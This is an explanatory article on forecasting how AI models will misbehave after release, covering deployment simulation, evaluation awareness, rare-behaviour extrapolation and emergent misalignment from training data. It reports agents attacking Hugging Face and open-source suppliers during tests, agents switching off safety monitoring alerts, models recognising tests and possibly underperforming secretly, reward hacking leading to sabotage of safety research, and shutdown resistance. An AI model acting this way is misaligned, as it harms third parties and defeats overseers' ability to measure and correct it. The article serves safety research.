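If the agent mistakes 5% of customers' sessions for tests, the rate after release will be

0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 40% = 38.25%

Adding more test cases of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing GPT-5.2 the full record of each conversation and asking whether it came from a test. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

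A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning text. The model stated that it was being tested for misbehaviour in 1.2% of samples from one group of such tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more broadly about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% and 76% of samples from the same two groups, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

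Real work can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. A reply in an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues gives the examples of tools that return errors and files that have changed since the model last read them. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour too. A developer who discards every conversation in which the model suspects a test may therefore discard the ones where it is most likely to cheat.

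### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's next step depends on files, programs and network services that may have changed since the original session. An unreleased agent could also harm live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the responses from the agent's tools.

They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses, and consult network services without changing anything. To test the simulations' realism, a judge model had to pick the real ending of a session over the simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

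That result depends on the judge, which was a version of GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one about 42% of the time. The simulations were still hard to distinguish from real sessions, but the judge did slightly better than chance. Even if it had done no better than chance, the forecast could still be wrong, because the judge might miss a small difference that affects the agent's behaviour.

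### Forecasts in later system cards

Developers often publish a report called a system card with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts for the model's largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, OpenAI predicted harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies, and 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5. It called a change significant if noise alone had less than a 10% chance of producing it, and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. By that standard, about one in ten behaviours with no real change will appear to have changed.

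OpenAI had also forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, but it later changed its simulation and measurement so much that it couldn't fairly compare the forecasts with the outcomes. It could only check how well the new simulator reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates of misbehaviour, and the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for other misbehaviour. This check tests the simulator but not the forecasts, because the model and the conversations were already known.

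The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. Because the earlier simulator had understated this behaviour by a factor of 21, this result is reassuring only if OpenAI's repairs worked.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, when used for coding work inside OpenAI, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of its real use inside the company found increases of similar size. This supports the forecast, though some simulated sessions continued work that an unfinished version of the model had begun.

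OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal. Neither model triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. But with no cases in 54,218, the true rate could be as high as about 5.5 per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

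Evaluation awareness complicates the comparison. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The last figure is hard to compare because, as OpenAI points out, several different models produced the original sessions. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this removes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning text revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs.

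This problem may get worse with later models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence for deployment simulation comes from OpenAI, which made the models, the simulator and the graders. OpenAI also holds the private conversations used to measure the outcomes, so outside researchers can check the arithmetic but can't remeasure the observed rates.

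The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's card for Astra, the model attacked suppliers of open-source software, who weren't part of the exercise, in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled access out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In September 2026, The Next Web reported later figures from the institute of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had half as many serious flags as Sol in simulated office work but was over four times as likely to make these attacks, so a forecast of which model will behave better in one kind of work can be wrong for another.

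Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, contained statements that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way. Transformer, a news site, quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to secretly underperform in tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

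METR (2026), another outside evaluator, says in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says that testing a model before release can't determine whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can still run their own simulation if they have conversations to start from. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations, recorded in 2023 and 2024 from people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer 100,000 of them. Predictions from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat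 predictions were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better, while guessing would be right half the time.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning text either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misbehaviour other than disallowed content from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This is plausible because the final answer may not reveal the model's doubts.

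Sheahan and Carroll also found that WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the older models in the recordings had never done it. But 95% of predictions were accurate only to within a factor of about 11, and errors were far larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little that resembles a coding agent's work.

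The public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). However, both may be measuring general quality rather than the rare, serious misconduct that Petri is meant to detect. The size of the errors in predictions from WildChat is known only for OpenAI's models, because only OpenAI compared its predictions with private data.

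### Behaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Developers can estimate the rate of a rare behaviour by simulating risky situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a broken test, and an agent sabotages a customer's code only in such conversations. A developer could simulate 100,000 conversations with broken tests and find 20 cases of sabotage, or one in 5,000. The estimated rate across all conversations would then be one in 5 million. This method works only if the developer already knows which situations are risky.

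Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the prompts most likely to cause the behaviour. Each prompt has some probability of producing it, even if tiny. When the behaviour is writing a particular text, the developer can calculate that probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the text to appear. The researchers found that the highest probability in a sample of prompts rises predictably as the sample grows.

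In an invented example, a developer calculates the probability that an agent will write a command that deletes a customer's files:

| Number of prompts | Largest probability for any prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 1 in 100 |

Running each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no deletions. But the highest chance that any one prompt causes a deletion grows tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts. If that continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a 1% chance of causing a deletion, and the worst of 10 million a 10% chance. The trend can't continue past 100 million prompts, where the chance would reach 100%.

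Extrapolation also assumes that later prompts come from the same mix as the tested ones. If the company gives its agent access to a new kind of database, the most dangerous prompts may be ones that no earlier user could have written.

### Two surprises in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a process for disclosing unexpected conduct by its models, along with six reports. In the most serious known case, two months earlier, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages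 and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

This case showed that studying conversations one at a time isn't always enough. Deployment simulation gives each conversation to a single copy of the model and grades one reply, so it can't show what hundreds of agents will do together. When OpenAI later examined GPT-5.6 Sol on similar hacking problems, 43% of the runs it sampled included speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them. The attack also happened during testing, before release, so a forecast of behaviour after release wouldn't cover it. The test lacked the protections that customers' sessions have, which OpenAI believes would have prevented the attack.

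The second case is smaller but harder to explain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks weakened and switched off alerts from a system that monitors OpenAI's models for misbehaviour. OpenAI said it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". The company had foreseen this kind of act, since its card for GPT-5.6 lists disabling monitoring systems as an example of serious misbehaviour.

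The assumption that an agent's behaviour does not affect how that behaviour is measured failed here. For example, a developer might forecast 20 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 sessions and rely on alerts to count them. If the agent misbehaves in 40 of 100,000 sessions but switches off the alerts in half of those 40, the developer will count 20 and conclude that the forecast was exactly right.

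## People's forecasts, and forecasts of what training will do

Most people who use a language model judge what else it can do from how it answers a few questions. They have no simulator and can't read the model's activations. Developers also rely on judgement when they choose training data, because they have to guess how the data will change a model's behaviour before they train it.

### From one answer to the next

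Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about how language models would perform. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

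For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. Their revisions were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict which pairs would change someone's mind (AUC 0.81). BERT predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people react more to failures.

Such inferences go wrong when a model's abilities don't go together the way a person's do. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made participants more confident that the model would get the other question right.

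A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler, single-variable calculus. Users who conclude that the second model is good at all mathematics will give it single-variable problems, and it will make more mistakes than the first.

To look for this in eight real models, the researchers scored people's expectations with

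yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the estimated chance of a right answer, y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score after rescaling (0.569) and the small model Alpaca had the worst (0.466). At 99%, the order reversed, with Alpaca first (0.392) and GPT-4 last (0.379).

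The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. With a threshold of 99%, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence about questions the model gets wrong, which is a little over 60% for both models. The gap between the models' scores is tiny and is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The estimates of b also came from BERT's imitation of the participants, and the models are now old. The more reliable finding is that expectations were too high for all eight models on the questions each model failed.

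### Emergent misalignment

Choosing training data requires a different forecast, of how examples of one kind will change a model's behaviour in all other situations. The best-known unforeseen change of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Betley, Evans and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw.

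The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Owain Evans discussed misalignment rates of 6% on questions the team had set in advance and 20% on questions selected because they brought out the behaviour. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples.

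Evans said the team found the effect by accident. They had trained the model on insecure code to see whether it could describe its habit of writing such code, and noticed that it also rated itself as poorly aligned. They tried open-ended questions only after that.

His explanation is that training raises the probability of code that could harm an unsuspecting user, and a model can fit such data by making its assistant character more malicious in general. Two control experiments fit this account. The misalignment almost vanished when the training code had no flaws, and mostly vanished when the code had flaws but the user had asked for them, for example for a class on computer security. But Evans's team worked out this explanation after seeing the result, and it has not yet been shown to predict new cases.

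The team also asked people to predict the result without telling them that it already had the answer. Evans told another podcast, 80,000 Hours, that the respondents didn't expect the result. He called this a "little survey" and gave no sample size or percentages, so his account is some evidence that the result was surprising, but it isn't enough to estimate how many experts would have missed it.

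Asking experts before they see a result is useful because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. But a survey like this can't measure how accurate experts are in general, because researchers have little reason to run one unless a result has surprised them. If experts could correctly predict 95 of 100 training results, and researchers surveyed them only about the other five, every survey would show the experts to be wrong.

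### Machine-learning researchers and GPT-5.6

Asking people about many datasets and scoring every answer is a better test. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that each made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours. The search favoured datasets that looked like ordinary training data and whose effects were hard to guess. One dataset consists of answers to everyday questions, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

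The study recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and kept the 21 who passed an attention check. Each researcher saw examples from eight datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Many datasets produced several behaviours, so there are two ways to score the answers.

| Predictor | Named any behaviour the dataset produced | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
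|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The second row shows the score from always giving the most common answer, which is that a dataset made a model more likely to resist being shut down. This was true of 67% of the datasets. The researchers scored below this baseline on the first measure, but nobody had told them how common that behaviour was. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose shutdown resistance, which accounts for most of the difference between its two scores. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison, and the model did much better than the researchers there too.

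Neither figure in that column measures accuracy on ordinary training data, because the datasets came from a search for ones with unexpected effects. Ye and colleagues also chose the study's 64 datasets to range from easy to hard, judging difficulty partly by how often GPT-5.6 models had guessed wrong. A different mix would have changed the model's score. The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, but a developer might study training data for much longer.

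People and models tended to do poorly on the same datasets. The participants scored 24 points above chance on the datasets where the GPT-5.6 models did best, but only 5 points above chance on those where the models did worst. A human reviewer would therefore be least useful on the datasets where the models do poorly.

### Forecasting misalignment before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of data, including harmless datasets and real conversations mixed with bad examples. Its benchmark covers 32 datasets, 17 target models and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure by more than harmless training would. The researchers then fine-tuned the models and measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions.

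Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. The researchers' own system reached 0.80 on the five most capable target models, using datasets it had not trained on. It works in four steps:

1. An AI agent searches the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns.
2. A language model reads the report and scores how strongly the data pushes towards each kind of failure.
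3. The system takes the highest of these scores as a measure of how far the data pushes towards misbehaviour in general.
4. A statistical formula combines this measure with the score for the failure in question, how often that failure emerged in earlier training runs, and how often the target model already shows it.

The formula relies almost entirely on the general measure from step 3, so the system mostly predicts which datasets will make a model worse overall. It has much less information for predicting in what ways the model will get worse.

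The system's Brier score was 0.134. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecast of 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, and the system removed roughly a fifth of that error. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases by risk almost as well (AUC 0.785), but its probabilities were inaccurate enough that its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

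### Can a model predict its own training?

Chen and colleagues also asked the target models to forecast the effects of their own coming training. Their forecasts had an AUC of 0.448, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, though with 426 test cases the difference could be due to chance. Because the targets were weaker than the outside forecasters, this doesn't test whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. The researchers also caution that the result may reflect how hard forecasting is in general rather than a particular lack of self-knowledge.

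There is also reason to expect little from self-prediction when forecasting the effects of training. A model might be able to compute the answer it would give now by simulating itself, but training changes the weights that produce that answer. To predict its later answers, the model would have to work out how thousands of examples will alter those weights, and it has no obvious advantage over an outsider at that task.

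Training a model to predict itself can also change its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that a Gemma model hardly changed, but a Llama model changed more, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. As with public announcements, the forecast stays correct only at a fixed point, where further training on the model's latest behaviour no longer changes that behaviour.

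### Forecasts from activations

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice. Ye and colleagues mention this line of research among possible ways to screen training data. The basic quantity is a projection, which measures how far a set of activations h lies along the direction v:

h · v / |v|

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a model on the answers in a training set and finds an average projection of 5 along the direction for malice. The model's own answers to the same prompts average 2. The difference of 3 suggests that training on these answers will make the model more malicious. To forecast how much more, the developer would need to know how such differences related to changes in behaviour in earlier training runs.

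The method also needs a direction that keeps its meaning during training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers took vectors from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, before it was trained as an assistant, and added them to the finished model's activations. The vectors still strengthened the corresponding traits. This is some evidence that directions keep their meaning, but the experiment didn't test how well projections predict a dataset's effects.

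In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that produces a predicted rate. Before training the model on a dataset, they ran it on every example and averaged its activations at the last token. They injected this average while the model answered test questions, much as in concept injection. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of real training.

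The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named a particular favourite, such as pandas when asked about animals. The training data never mentioned the favourite openly.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted after training | Actual after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

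The first two forecasts were close. The third had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the fourth had the wrong direction. Even the successes may overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of injection strengths and reported the best result. A developer who hadn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which strength would give the best result.

The method did no better at ranking datasets by danger. It predicted that two sets of ordinary instructions would make Qwen3-14B unsafe more often than two sets of code would, but after training, both code sets led to higher rates of unsafe behavior. The secure code raised the rate slightly more than the insecure code, so the contrast that Evans's team found in GPT-4o didn't appear in this model.

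### What a forecast has to cover

Developers can't rely on removing malicious examples, because harmless data can have similar effects. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% and 4.5% of models' coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on two sets of harmless preferences, one of them about aesthetics. It cites a rate of about 4% for training on deliberately bad code. Some of these misaligned answers may be a side effect of any narrow training, since Evans put the rate at 1% or 2% after training on secure code.

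*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model's misalignment rate changes with the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. A developer might correctly forecast that 5% of a model's answers will be misaligned and still not know whether the model will insult users or alter broken tests.

A model that learns to cheat on tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. Evans told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Anthropic gave a Claude model its standard coding training, but included some tasks where the model could get a high score by cheating. The model learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. A developer who leaves broken tests in the training tasks may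 therefore get an agent that does much worse things than alter tests.

None of the forecasting methods above has published results for commercial-scale training. Ye and colleagues used about 150 examples per dataset and Chen and colleagues used 1,000, whereas a commercial model learns from many large datasets together. Ye and colleagues cite the case of Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model whose training included a dataset meant to teach business skills. Anthropic discovered only after deployment that this data had made the model more dishonest.
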